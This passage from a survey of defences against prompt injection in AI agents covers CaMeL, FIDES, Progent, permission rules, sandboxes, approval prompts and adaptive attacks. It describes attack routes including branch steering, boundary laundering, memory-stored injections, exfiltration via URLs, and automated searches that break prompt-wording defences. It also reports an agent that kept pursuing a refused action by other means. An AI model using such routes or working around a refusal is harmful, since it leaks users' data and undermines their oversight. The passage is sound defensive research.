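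A developer can write a different policy for each tool. In AgentDojo's banking workplace, for example, the policy for changing a password requires the new password to come from a trusted source. When a policy blocks a call, the system can ask the user to approve it. It would have to ask even for the real auditor's address, because the label records where the address came from, not whether it is correct.

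Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL, using OpenAI's o3 as the model, completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. None of the injections CaMeL is meant to stop succeeded. CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent.

Other tests, including Hu and colleagues', have found much larger losses. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL without attacks, using Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and it completed 49 of the 97 tasks. Its policies blocked at least 17 of the others, and in 22 more the program didn't do what the user wanted. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) report in *The LLMbda Calculus* that turning on the policy checks halves CaMeL's utility in the banking workplace. A CaMeL score therefore means little unless you know which planner model was used and whether the policies were on.

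The planner's main difficulty is that it has to write code for data it will never see, whereas an ordinary agent can look at a tool's output and work out its structure. Peters-Gill and colleagues therefore had to give CaMeL a full description of what every tool returns, as CaMeL's own evaluation had done.

### FIDES

FIDES, a design by Costa and colleagues, chooses one tool call at a time instead of writing a whole program in advance. It also hides less data from the planner. When a tool returns an email, FIDES checks the label of each field, passes the trusted fields to the planner, and replaces the untrusted ones, such as the subject and body, with variables.

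The planner can have a quarantined model process a hidden field, or it can inspect the field itself. Inspecting it adds the text to the planner's context and makes that context untrusted from then on, so the policy checks will block consequential actions. CaMeL's planner cannot inspect the field itself. Its program can branch on the quarantined model's output, but the planner cannot read that output and revise its plan.

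Costa and colleagues also propose recording a value's type in its label. A policy could then let an untrusted yes-or-no answer decide whether to create a calendar event, because an attacker controls only one bit. They did not test this exception. Garby and colleagues object that such exceptions are hard to audit, because nobody can tell from a given run whether a value that got through was harmless or a leak.

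The table gives the share of AgentDojo tasks that GPT-4o completed without an attack.

| Workplace | No defence | Policy checks only | FIDES with policy checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

In the attack tests, 152 injections succeeded against the undefended agent and 21 against FIDES without policy checks. With policy checks, none succeeded against either design. The security therefore comes from the checks, and hiding the untrusted fields restores some of the utility lost to them. In the travel workplace, hiding the fields reduced utility, because the policies already allow many travel tools to run in an untrusted context and GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

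The zero has two limitations. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, so their labels fitted the test exactly. The developer of a real mail assistant doesn't have a list of the fields attackers will use. Costa and colleagues also did not count cases in which injected text changed only the wording of a message, such as a misleading summary, because nothing went to the wrong person.

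Kolluri and colleagues, an overlapping team, argue that utility scores are unfair to these defences because, in practice, people don't let an undefended agent act freely. Coding assistants, for example, ask for approval before most consequential actions. The team therefore measured the share of AgentDojo tasks that an agent completes without asking for approval. With o3-mini, the share was 24.3% for an agent that asks before every consequential action, 35.5% for one that asks only when a policy check fails, and 50.1% for FIDES. Their own design, Prudentia, reached 59.1%. Prudentia gives its planner the policies so that it can account for them when planning, whereas FIDES's planner receives information about a policy only when a call fails.

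Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse an email, which changes the email's label to trusted. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user answers one question instead of ten. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed an average of 19.2 approvals over the whole benchmark and completed 73.2% of the tasks, while FIDES needed 36.8 approvals and completed 75.7%. But a user who endorses the wrong email permits every action that it leads to. Kolluri and colleagues assumed that users would reject actions caused by an injection, and did not test this with people.

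### Checking a program before it runs

CaMeL detects a forbidden call only when the program reaches it. By then, earlier steps have used tokens and may have changed something. CaMeLoT, a system by Nikolaou and colleagues, examines the program before it runs. It turns the program into a finite-state machine, a map of every point the program can reach and every route between them. It marks as untrusted every variable that depends, or might depend, on untrusted data. A model checker, a standard tool for verifying hardware and software, then searches all the routes for one that breaks a rule.

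For the auditor request, the rule would be:

always (the program sends an email ⇒ the recipient's address is trusted)

The checker finds the route on which the address came from the quarantined model. CaMeLoT describes that route to the planner, which rewrites and resubmits the program, up to a fixed number of times. This happens before any tool runs, so no actions need to be undone.

Rules of this kind can also cover the order of events, which CaMeL's policies cannot easily express because they apply to one call at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues describe an agent that helps security analysts. It may not disconnect a computer from the network without a person's approval, and it must eventually resolve or escalate every incident ticket it opens. CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe programs written to break rules like these, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers chose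 rules that go beyond what CaMeL can express, so the result shows what kinds of rules CaMeLoT can handle but is not a fair comparison of security.

CaMeLoT could fully reproduce 22 of CaMeL's 28 AgentDojo policies. The other six depend on facts known only when the program runs, such as who can open a shared file at that moment, so CaMeL's checks are still needed. CaMeLoT also simplifies loops in a way that can make it reject a safe program.

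### Agents that use a screen

Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted both CaMeL and FIDES to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. Such agents normally look at the screen before every action, but in the adapted CaMeL the planner never sees it. Instead, the planner writes one long program in advance, with branches for what might appear. A quarantined model describes what is on the screen, a second check returns true or false (whether the login page is open, for example), and the interpreter follows the matching branch. The average program had 41.1 tool calls and 39.7 branches, compared with 4.9 and 3.7 for CaMeL on AgentDojo.

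Foerster and colleagues report that the design keeps up to 57% of a leading model's performance on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks. This figure comes from 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do without the defence. The defended agent completed 62 of them in at least one of five attempts, but only 31 (28%) on the first attempt. The first-attempt result is closer to what a user would experience. The CaMeL version used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent. The FIDES version used 29.6 times as many, because it resends the full history to the planner at every step.

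Text on the screen cannot add an action to the program, but it can influence which branch the interpreter takes, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. An attacker who controls part of a web page can make the quarantined model misreport what is there, so that the agent follows a branch the planner wrote for a different situation. Policies do little to prevent this, because "click at this position" could mean anything from closing a window to making a payment. Foerster and colleagues tried comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code and checking with a second model, but attacks got past both defences.

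### When one agent's data becomes another's request

Labels protect an agent only as long as the software keeps them attached to the data. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' job-applicant example, one agent's untrusted text became part of another agent's request, which they call boundary laundering.

They also prove that the problem is general. The proof covers any hierarchy of two or more agents in which at least one has a tool that returns untrusted data, and the agents are flexible enough to use one tool's result in a call to another. In every such hierarchy, some user request leads to untrusted data ending up in another agent's instructions, even if every agent is secure by itself.

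Multi-CaMeL splits each call between agents into a message and a set of variables. The receiving planner can read the message but not the variables. The interpreter blocks any message that depends even partly on a tool's output, so text derived from that output has to be passed as a variable, with its labels attached. The evaluation covered 949 attacked cases per model in each setup.

| Model | No protection | CaMeL in each agent | Labels carried between agents |
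|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average attack success rate | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The 0.2% amounts to only about nine successful attacks in 4,745 attempts, but all of them worked through boundary laundering, so the drop to zero is good evidence that the remedy closes that gap. Nearly all of the 12.9% comes from two older models. The attacks were static, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating GPT-5.5's score as evidence of general resistance.

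AssetOpsBench is a benchmark in which groups of agents answer questions about industrial equipment. On 112 of its tasks, using CaMeL in each agent reduced the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, or 13.4 for the two strongest models. Carrying the labels between agents reduced it by another 3.2 points, or 0.85 for the strongest two. Most failures happened because the planner had committed to a program before seeing any data. Sometimes an agent could not find data for the requested dates and returned data for other dates, and the program that had called it continued anyway.

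Multi-CaMeL works for agents arranged in a tree, each with one superior. Agents that share memory or write to each other as equals have no single point at which to separate requests from data.

### Who attaches the first label

Even if software combines labels correctly, the result can be wrong if the initial labels were wrong. Narisetty and colleagues found that none of the systems they surveyed fully specified how to assign those initial labels.

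Email, for example, is hard to label as trusted or untrusted. Costa and colleagues suggest that a sender's address could count as trusted if the mail server has authenticated it with DMARC, but someone still has to decide whose messages to trust. An attacker who takes over an employee's account can send trusted instructions if the company trusts all mail from employees. But if it trusts no mail, an assistant cannot act on a genuine request from the finance director without asking the user.

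Developers will also forget to label some data, so it matters how a system treats unlabelled data. According to Narisetty and colleagues, the deployed form of FIDES treats it as trusted. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt's system, Conflux, instead does not act if any input has an unknown author. That is safer, but one unlabelled file can stop a whole task.

Copying can also erase the record of where data came from. Suppose a trusted employee copies an attacker's text into a new document, and the document system records only the employee as its author. The system then no longer applies the attacker's restrictions to that text. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt prove that Conflux never lets an agent take an action that someone who influenced it was not allowed to take. But the proof assumes that a document's record names everyone whose content went into it. Ordinary office software does not keep such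 records when people copy and paste.

The same thing happens when the user pastes text into the assistant, since a paragraph copied from the stranger's email gets the label T. The software could mark pasted text as untrusted, but the assistant would then refuse to act on a to-do list that the user had written in another program.

### Leaks through the course of a program

Labels follow data from one value to the next, but information can also leak through which actions a program takes. Suppose a program sends a supplier a routine reminder only if the draft budget is above a certain sum. The reminder contains no figures from the budget, but a supplier who knows the rule can tell whether the budget is above that sum by whether the reminder arrives. Security researchers call this an implicit flow.

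FIDES does not try to prevent implicit flows. Costa and colleagues explain that under a complete ban, an agent that had read anything secret could do almost nothing that an outsider might notice. CaMeL does track some implicit flows, but Garby and colleagues found two gaps. First, CaMeL labels only the steps that run, so it misses cases where a value reveals a secret because the program skipped a step. Computer scientists have known about this weakness in such trackers since the 1970s. Second, the loop that retries a program after a failure is outside the part of CaMeL that tracks labels. Whether a policy refused an attempt reveals a little information, and many attempts can reveal a whole secret.

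An outsider who sends an email does not write CaMeL's program, so they can exploit these leaks only if the planner happened to include a suitable branch. This makes the leaks harder to exploit than an ordinary injection, but does not rule them out.

Garby and colleagues present LLMbda, a small programming language for agents in which every value has a label that each step of a program updates. They proved, with the proof checker Lean, that changing data an observer is not allowed to see cannot change the probabilities of what that observer does see, except for whether the program finishes. The theorem covers every program in the language, including those a model writes while it is working. In AgentDojo's banking workplace, an agent built this way completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without policy checks, and attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs. The theorem guarantees that the labels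 are tracked correctly, but not that a developer's policies forbid everything they should.

### Labels that spread too far

The rule for combining labels assumes that every input influenced the output. If a model reads twelve emails and writes "You have a meeting at three", the sentence inherits the restrictions of all twelve, although it depends on only one. *Sightline* (2026) uses the term "label creep" for the labels that a value inherits from inputs that did not affect it. *GIF* (2026) attributes the problem to most systems tracking information around the model and not through it.

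Both papers propose estimating which inputs affected an output. On AgentDojo, with a small open model as the agent, *Sightline*'s method removed half of the label creep but missed a real flow in 3.9% of episodes. An attacker might benefit from one of those misses, so a developer who uses such a method gives up some certainty for utility. Costa and colleagues mention a more cautious approach by Siddiqui and others, which finds the messages that affected the answer and has the model write it again after seeing only those. The less restrictive label is then justified because the model did not see the other messages when it wrote the final answer.

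How agents are connected also affects how much utility they lose under information-flow control. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) analyses networks of agents without running a language model. Some features of a network predicted this loss with a rank correlation of up to 0.96, and denser networks lost less utility.

An agent can sometimes avoid the loss by changing the order of its actions. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt point out that reading from another source can only reduce what an agent may do, so it should take sensitive actions before it reads untrusted text. If the user asks the assistant to send the finance director the draft budget and summarise the morning's mail, it can do both by sending the budget first. Reordering doesn't help when a single action needs both untrusted text and sensitive data, such as a reply to an outsider's email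 that quotes from the budget.

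## Which limits on tools and actions contain an agent that has been deceived?

CaMeL and FIDES track where data came from, but Narisetty and colleagues point out that a developer has to rebuild an agent around them. A developer can instead keep the agent as it is and limit what it can do with its tools. These limits are meant to keep the damage small when an attacker deceives the model.

OpenAI compares an AI agent to a customer-service worker who can give out refunds and gift cards. Some customers will lie, perhaps by claiming that a refund never arrived, and others will make threats. The worker's employer expects some of them to succeed, so its software limits how much any customer can receive, even if the worker fails to detect a lie.

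### Sources, sinks and the lethal trifecta

OpenAI combines this comparison with source-sink analysis, an established method in security engineering. A source is a way for an attacker to influence the system, and a sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. An attack needs both. For the mail assistant, the source is the inbox, which anyone can write to, and the obvious sink is the tool that sends mail. The assistant can use that tool harmlessly, to thank a colleague for lunch, or harmfully, to send the draft budget to a stranger. The developer can't block the inbox, because the assistant exists to read mail, but can restrict the sending tool.

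Sinks are easy to overlook. In EchoLeak, the data left through an image address that the victim's browser requested, not through a tool for sending. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) therefore counts a tool as a way for data to get out if it can request a web address, load an image or even show the user a link.

Willison's trifecta consists of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker can easily trick an agent that has all three into sending out the private data. A single tool can provide all three. GitHub's official connector for AI agents let them open private code, read public bug reports that anyone can file, and propose public changes that could contain the private code. Vendors have promptly fixed almost all the cases Willison lists, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave.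 But they can't protect users who connect several tools themselves and give an agent all three without noticing.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the trifecta into a design rule. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in a session:

- A: it can process untrusted input.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
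- C: it can change something or communicate externally.

Property C is broader than Willison's third condition. An agent that reads mail from strangers and can delete company files, but cannot send anything out, breaks Meta's rule even though it falls outside the trifecta.

Meta applies the rule to a mail assistant in three ways. Without A, the assistant reads only mail from trusted senders, such as close friends. Without B, it works in a test environment with no real mail or sensitive systems. Without C, it can send mail only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft. Each version gives up something people want from a mail assistant. If a task needs all three properties, Meta says the agent should not work autonomously and needs at least human approval or another reliable check.

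An agent may change its combination of capabilities during a session. It could browse the web without access to private data, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The loss has to be permanent because an injection from the web may still be in the agent's context.

Under the rule, a new session also counts as a clean start, which is doubtful for an agent with long-term memory. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body for AI developers, warns that an agent can store an injection in its memory and act on it much later. For example, an assistant could read the stranger's email on Monday, in a session without access to private files, and act on it in a session with access on Tuesday. Meta doesn't present the rule as a complete defence, and notes that it doesn't prevent lesser harms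 such as misinformation in the agent's answers.

### Permissions for a single task

An agent needs different tools for different tasks. The mail assistant needs to send mail when the user asks it to write to someone, but not when asked for a summary. If it always has permission to send mail, an injection can exploit that permission even during a summary. Under the principle of least privilege, the assistant would get only the permissions its current task requires.

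Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a system that does this with a policy check on every tool call. A policy is a list of rules. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids its use, and can set conditions on the arguments, which are the values in the call. Two rules from the paper's main example, slightly simplified, are:

allow read_emails when recent = 20

allow send_slack_msg when to = alice

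The conditions can also compare numbers, check that a value is on a list, or match a pattern of text, such as any address at a certain domain. When the agent produces a tool call, ordinary code checks it against the rules for that tool, starting with the rules that forbid calls. The first rule whose conditions match determines whether the call is allowed, and if none matches, the code blocks the call. When the code blocks a call, it normally returns a message explaining why, so the agent can continue with the rest of the task. A developer can instead have it stop the agent or ask the user.

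Progent uses a language model to write the first policy for each request, because nobody could write them all by hand. The model is given only the user's request and the list of tools, both of which Progent treats as trusted. The agent may later discover, often from untrusted content, that it needs more permissions. Progent therefore lets a language model propose policy changes, but handles changes that add permissions differently from those that only remove them.

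Let A(P) be the set of all tool calls that policy P allows. A change from P to P′ is a narrowing if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

and otherwise an expansion. To find out which it is, Progent uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions. Here it determines whether there is any tool call that P′ would allow and P would not. Narrowings take effect automatically, while expansions need approval. The set of permitted calls can therefore only shrink between approvals, even if an attacker completely controls the model that proposes the changes.

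In the paper's example, the user asks the agent to do whatever a certain email from Alice says.

1. The first policy allows only a search for that email.
2. Alice's email asks for a summary of recent mail, posted to the user's account on Slack, a chat service. The model proposes permission to read mail, look up Slack accounts and post to Slack. This is an expansion, so somebody has to approve it.
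3. The agent looks up the account name. The model now proposes to allow posts only to that account, a narrowing that takes effect automatically.
4. The agent reads the recent mail, which includes an injected instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. If this fools the model, it proposes permission to send mail. The solver identifies an expansion, and the approver can refuse.
5. The agent posts the summary to Slack, as the policy allows.

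Steps 2 and 4 show why approval is necessary. In both, text in an email leads to a request for more permissions, and the solver can't distinguish Alice's legitimate email from the attack. It only ensures that neither email can add a permission unnoticed.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo and on Agent Security Bench, which has ten kinds of agent and five attack templates. The table shows the share of attacked cases in which the attack succeeded.

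| Test | Model running the agent | No defence | Progent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| Agent Security Bench | GPT-4o | 70.3% | 3.9% |
| AgentDojo | Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.8% | 0.5% |
| AgentDojo | Meta-SecAlign-70B | 4.8% | 0.3% |

Utility stayed about the same or fell slightly. The last model in the table has had SecAlign-style training, so the result suggests that Progent can add to the protection from such training. Most of the remaining failures on Agent Security Bench involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. Shi and colleagues doubt that a person could have told the two apart without knowing which tools to trust.

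In these tests, Progent automatically approved every expansion to simulate a careless user, so the guarantee about expansions contributed nothing to the 1.0%. That figure depends on how well GPT-4o wrote and updated the policies. The first policy alone reduced attack success on AgentDojo to 2.5%. Refusing every expansion was more secure than approving every one, and a careful human reviewer brought the rate to 0%. But Shi and colleagues assumed this reviewer would never add a malicious recipient, so the result shows what good approval decisions could achieve but doesn't measure how people would decide. The attacks were also static, although the rate rose only marginally in the team's own adaptive tests.

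In the AgentDojo comparison, Progent, which checks arguments as well as tool names, had higher utility and let fewer attacks through than a defence that had a model choose the necessary tools in advance and removed the rest. That defence did worse because it could only allow or block a whole tool. For example, an assistant that has to email the user's boss needs the tool for sending mail, and without a condition on the recipient, it could also email a stranger.

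Progent does not cover attacks that stay within the permissions the task needs. If the user asks for a summary, Progent blocks any attempt to send the budget. But if the user asks the assistant to answer everyone who wrote this morning, the policy has to allow mail to the stranger. It could forbid attachments, but it could hardly forbid every sentence that might contain a figure from the budget. Progent also does not prevent false summaries, because they are not tool calls. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that the guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that people make mistakes when writing them.

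### Restricting where data can go

A developer can also set permanent limits on who an agent can message, whatever the task. Considus, the maker of a tool that connects assistants to Proton Mail accounts, describes several such limits in *Prompt injection, where each Proton Bridge MCP defence stops* (2026). In one setting, the assistant can file mail and write drafts but has no tool for sending. In another, it can send, but only to addresses that the software has read in a message header, such as the "From" or "Cc" line. The software refuses an address that has appeared only in the text of an email or in an attachment. The user can add exceptions in a settings file that the assistant can't change.

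This rule stops an email that tells the assistant to forward invoices to a new address. It does not stop the budget email, because the stranger asks for a reply and their address is in the "From" line. A fixed list of approved recipients would stop it, but then the assistant couldn't answer a new customer until someone added them to the list. Even a list limited to colleagues would allow internal fraud like the October 2026 invoice emails.

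Web addresses are harder to restrict, because an address can contain private data. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains why a list of trusted sites isn't enough. Many legitimate sites redirect visitors elsewhere, so a request to a trusted site may end up on an attacker's. A strict list would also block many harmless pages, and frequent warnings could train people to click through them without thinking.

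OpenAI's alternative, Safe Url, checks the exact address instead of the site. OpenAI runs a crawler that records public web pages, as a search engine does, and the crawler has no access to users' conversations. An address it has already recorded is therefore unlikely to contain a particular user's secrets, so ChatGPT may load it automatically. Otherwise, the software tells the agent to try another approach or warns the user that the link may include information from the conversation.

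The warning asks the user to decide whether to share the information. OpenAI's example, in a help page, is a car-search link that reveals that the user lives in London. The user may well want the search service to know this, and no general rule could make that choice for everyone. Some warnings have nothing to do with the user's data, because a few sites ask OpenAI not to catalogue them and ChatGPT then has to ask for confirmation for all of their links.

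OpenAI reports that most attacks it knows of try to get ChatGPT to send information from a conversation to a third party, and that they usually fail because the model refuses. Safe Url is for cases where the model is deceived. It doesn't make a page's content trustworthy or stop an injection from influencing an answer. In *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on the blog Embrace The Red, a security researcher calls Safe Url a significant improvement but says that small leaks remain possible. The researcher had earlier found that some OpenAI apps lacked the first version of the protection, and warns that developers may not apply the new one everywhere.

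### Sandboxes, caps and logs

Limiting who an agent can email does not restrict everything it can do by running code. A sandbox confines such an agent to an isolated environment with access only to certain files and network connections. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes a sandbox designed for nine agents at a healthcare technology company. Each agent can connect only to the outside services it needs. A separate program holds the passwords and access keys and adds them to the agent's requests, so the agent never sees them. An earlier audit had found 12 such keys in one agent's configuration file.

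The sandbox adds 2 to 5 milliseconds when the agent opens a network connection, while the model takes 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to answer. Reading files takes 20% to 40% longer. Maiti, an executive at the company, matched each layer of the design to known attacks, which is weaker evidence than attacking the finished system. A sandbox would do little to stop the budget email, because the assistant needs the mail server to do its job and the budget would leave through that server like any other message.

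Caps and delays limit the damage from actions that the agent is allowed to take. A cap on refunds works best in the payment system, where every request has to pass through it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends placing each limit as close as possible to the effect it controls. The cap also has to cover repeated refunds, because a limit of $50 per refund still allows a loss of $5,000 if an attacker can make 100 requests.

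A developer can also replace a permanent action with a reversible one, for example by having the assistant move mail to a trash folder instead of deleting it. This doesn't help with leaks, because nobody can take back the budget once the stranger has read it. OpenAI therefore suggests judging an agent by its "maximum completed effect", the most serious thing it can finish before someone or something else has to decide.

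A cap doesn't prevent actions that are within the limit but outside the task. In OpenAI's example, an agent that processes invoices notices that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The supplier and the amount are within its limits, but nobody asked it to enter into a contract. OpenAI recommends independent approval for new commitments like this. This is separation of duties, an old accounting rule that whoever proposes a payment must not also approve it.

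For agents, the approver can be another person or ordinary code outside the agent's control. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, tested a version that cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 98.3% to 7.7% but refused 11.1% of legitimate tasks. Much of the improvement came from its sandbox. If the approver is a second agent that reads the same untrusted content, one injection may deceive both.

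Logs can reveal an attack while it is still failing, although they do not block it. David C points out that attackers usually have to refine their text, so a series of refused tool calls may be an early warning. OpenAI recommends recording who started the task, which action the agent attempted, where the data was going, who approved the action and what changed. Investigators can then tell a blocked attempt from a completed leak. They also need separate ways to stop the agent and cancel its credentials, because an access key that the agent has already passed to another service may keep working after the agent stops. The logs may contain private mail, so an organisation has to protect them and keep only what it needs.

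### Asking the user

Meta's rule, Progent and Safe Url all leave the decision to the user when the software can't make it. The user is in some ways the ideal judge, because they have context that a filter lacks. For example, someone who asked only for a summary has good reason to refuse when they see "Send the draft budget to this address?"

In practice, many people don't read permission prompts. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) reports a study with 16 users of AI agents. Only three said they read the prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss them. The sample was small, and the figures are self-reported.

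A larger collection of cases supports this. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) traces 105 of 290 reports about agents and files partly to failures of user review. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of approval prompts in a session. In 31, the approval prompt didn't tell the user enough. A few reports had both problems. A collection like this can't show how often users approve or refuse correctly.

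Fatigue also makes past approvals a poor guide to what users want. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, someone who keeps approving an action may do so because they are tired or under pressure to finish, not because they trust the agent. Software that asks less often after repeated approvals could therefore be treating fatigue or pressure as trust.

In the same study, one interviewee refused several of an agent's requests, but the agent carried on using another approach, and the interviewee could not tell whether it still respected the limit. Progent's standard message after a blocked call also encourages the agent to try other tools or arguments. Trying alternatives is safe only if they all pass through the same policy check. The version of Progent that users can add to a finished product without modifying it can't check the product's built-in tools.

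Even attentive users can judge only what an approval prompt shows them. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line. A command to run a script may look routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. OpenAI advises showing the action's effect, the data involved and the destination instead of just the name of a familiar service. But an individual step may still look harmless when the harm comes from several steps combined, the problem named in the title of *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026).

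A clear confirmation prompt also doesn't help if the user doesn't know the facts needed to check it. If the stranger has supplied a false address for the auditor, the prompt shows the right document and a plausible address. The user may not remember the real address, and would then have to look it up somewhere other than this morning's mail to detect the fraud.

The confirmation must also be outside the agent's control. In the mail tool that Considus describes, the assistant is supposed to show the user the recipient, subject and text, and then mark the message as confirmed. A deceived assistant could mark the message without showing it to the user. The tool's maker calls this check "a speed bump and not a wall" and relies instead on the restriction on recipients.

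Asking users for approval less often can reduce fatigue. On AgentDojo, only 6% of Progent's policy changes were expansions that would have needed approval. *Options, Not Clicks* proposes a tool that lets users set a lasting rule, such as never sending a certain tax form to anyone, which the software then enforces. Another option is to let a model decide when to ask, as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, does in its "auto mode". Willison reports that this mode became the default on several subscription plans in 2026. It avoids many interruptions, but the model can make mistakes too. OpenAI's enterprise guide says that such advisory checks should never be the only protection against something that must not happen automatically.

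### Permissions for the mail assistant

The table shows how the budget email would fare under different permissions. It assumes that the stranger has fully deceived the assistant and that the software enforces the permissions correctly. The budget is attached to an older message.

| What the assistant may do | Can the budget reach the stranger? | Harms that remain | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
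| Read all mail and send to anyone | Yes | Leaks, fraud in the user's name, false summaries | Nothing |
| Read all mail and write summaries without links or images | Only if the user sends it | A false summary may persuade the user to send the budget or pay a fake invoice | Drafts and replies |
| Read all mail and save drafts | Only if the user sends the draft | The user may send a draft without reading it properly | Replies without the user's involvement |
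| Read all mail and send only to colleagues | Not directly | The assistant may forward a fake invoice to accounts, or confidential data to the wrong colleague | Replies to outsiders |
| Read one message at a time and reply to its sender | No | The assistant may make false promises in the user's name | Answers that depend on other mail |
| Read all mail and send to anyone after the user confirms | Only if the user approves | The user may approve out of habit, or fail to recognise a false address | Time and attention |

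The assistant reads the stranger's email in every row, so it could still tell the user something false. The other risks depend on which permissions the task needs. With per-task policies, the same assistant could work with the second row's permissions when the user wants a summary, and get permission to write to one named colleague when the user asks for that. These limits help least when the assistant has to answer all the morning's mail using everything in the mailbox, because that task needs permissions close to those in the first row.

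### What published guidance recommends

Official and industry guidance now largely assumes that some injections will succeed. In a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C advises developers to assume that a deceived model could do whatever an attacker with direct access to its tools could do. He therefore recommends concentrating on safeguards that constrain the system's actions without using a language model. The post links its advice to a European standard on security for AI systems. Marking untrusted text can make attacks harder, but David C warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases, and against products that claim to "stop" prompt injection.

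David C also recommends a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. A stranger can't open the user's files or send mail from the user's account, so an assistant that has read the stranger's email shouldn't be able to either. This is close to Biba's rule about reading untrusted data, and it makes the assistant less useful in the same way.

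In a brief, the Frontier Model Forum recommends putting limits on tools and actions outside the model's reasoning, where no text can override them, and adding classifiers as a further layer. It advises developers to give an agent only the data and actions it needs, and suggests keeping higher-risk agents from having all three parts of the trifecta. Some developers also offer a "logged out" mode, in which an agent can browse without access to the user's accounts. The Forum recommends human confirmation for serious or irreversible actions, but acknowledges that if users click through the prompts, confirmation may create only an "illusion of oversight".

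OpenAI's enterprise guide gives similar advice in more detail. It says that untrusted content should never be enough to authorise a consequential action, and that credentials should be short-lived and limited to the task. It adds that an update may let a read-only connector write or send data, so somebody should review the new capability before the agent can use it.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the guidance applies established security principles to agents. Neither the Forum's brief nor OpenAI's guide includes tests of how much its recommendations reduce successful attacks. Agent developers also have a commercial interest in advice that lets organisations keep using agents, though David C, who works for a government agency, reaches much the same conclusions.

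The Forum and OpenAI both acknowledge that strict limits can make agents less useful. OpenAI warns that controls that obstruct legitimate work may drive employees to unsupervised tools. The Forum would like agents to receive each permission only when a task needs it and lose it immediately afterwards, but lists this as an open research question. For example, an assistant that updates the user's calendar from the inbox every day needs to read strangers' mail and change the calendar each time, and users want it so that they don't have to approve the same thing every morning.

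## How well do the defences hold when attackers adapt to them?

An organisation that wants its agent to keep useful permissions has to rely more on its other defences. It therefore needs to know how far to trust the published scores for those defences, most of which come from static tests.

### What a static test measures

Suppose a developer collects 500 known injections and adjusts a mail assistant's filter until it catches all of them. The attack success rate is then 0%, but only for those 500 texts. The stranger's budget email isn't one of them. If the filter catches it anyway, the stranger can reword it and send it again.

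Even a very large collection of past attacks doesn't represent the next one, because attackers look for the cases that a defence handles badly. Fixed tests work well in much of machine learning because the test cases resemble the inputs the system will get in use. For example, a model that correctly reads 98% of a random sample of handwritten postcodes will read about 98% of the rest, since nobody is altering the postcodes to confuse it.

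A defence can get a perfect score on a static test without providing any protection. In the tests reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), AgentDojo's standard attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence in place, so a defence that did nothing would have got a perfect score. When the researchers' software could revise its attacks, it succeeded in 75% of the scenarios.

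Image recognition research had the same problem earlier. Leading conferences published defences against doctored images, and other researchers regularly broke them with variants of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, argue that language model researchers have forgotten this lesson and test their defences less well than image researchers did ten years ago.

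### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported tests of twelve defences, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks. The original evaluations of most of them reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers used automated search, in which software generates a text, checks the result and tries again. They also ran a contest in which over 500 people attacked some of the defences. They assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence worked, not how much computing power it would take to break.

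Three of the twelve defences add wording to the prompt. One of them, spotlighting, marks off untrusted text. On the AgentDojo benchmark, static attacks succeeded against it as little as 1% of the time, but attacks found by automated search succeeded over 95% of the time. Automated search did equally well against the sandwich defence, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text.

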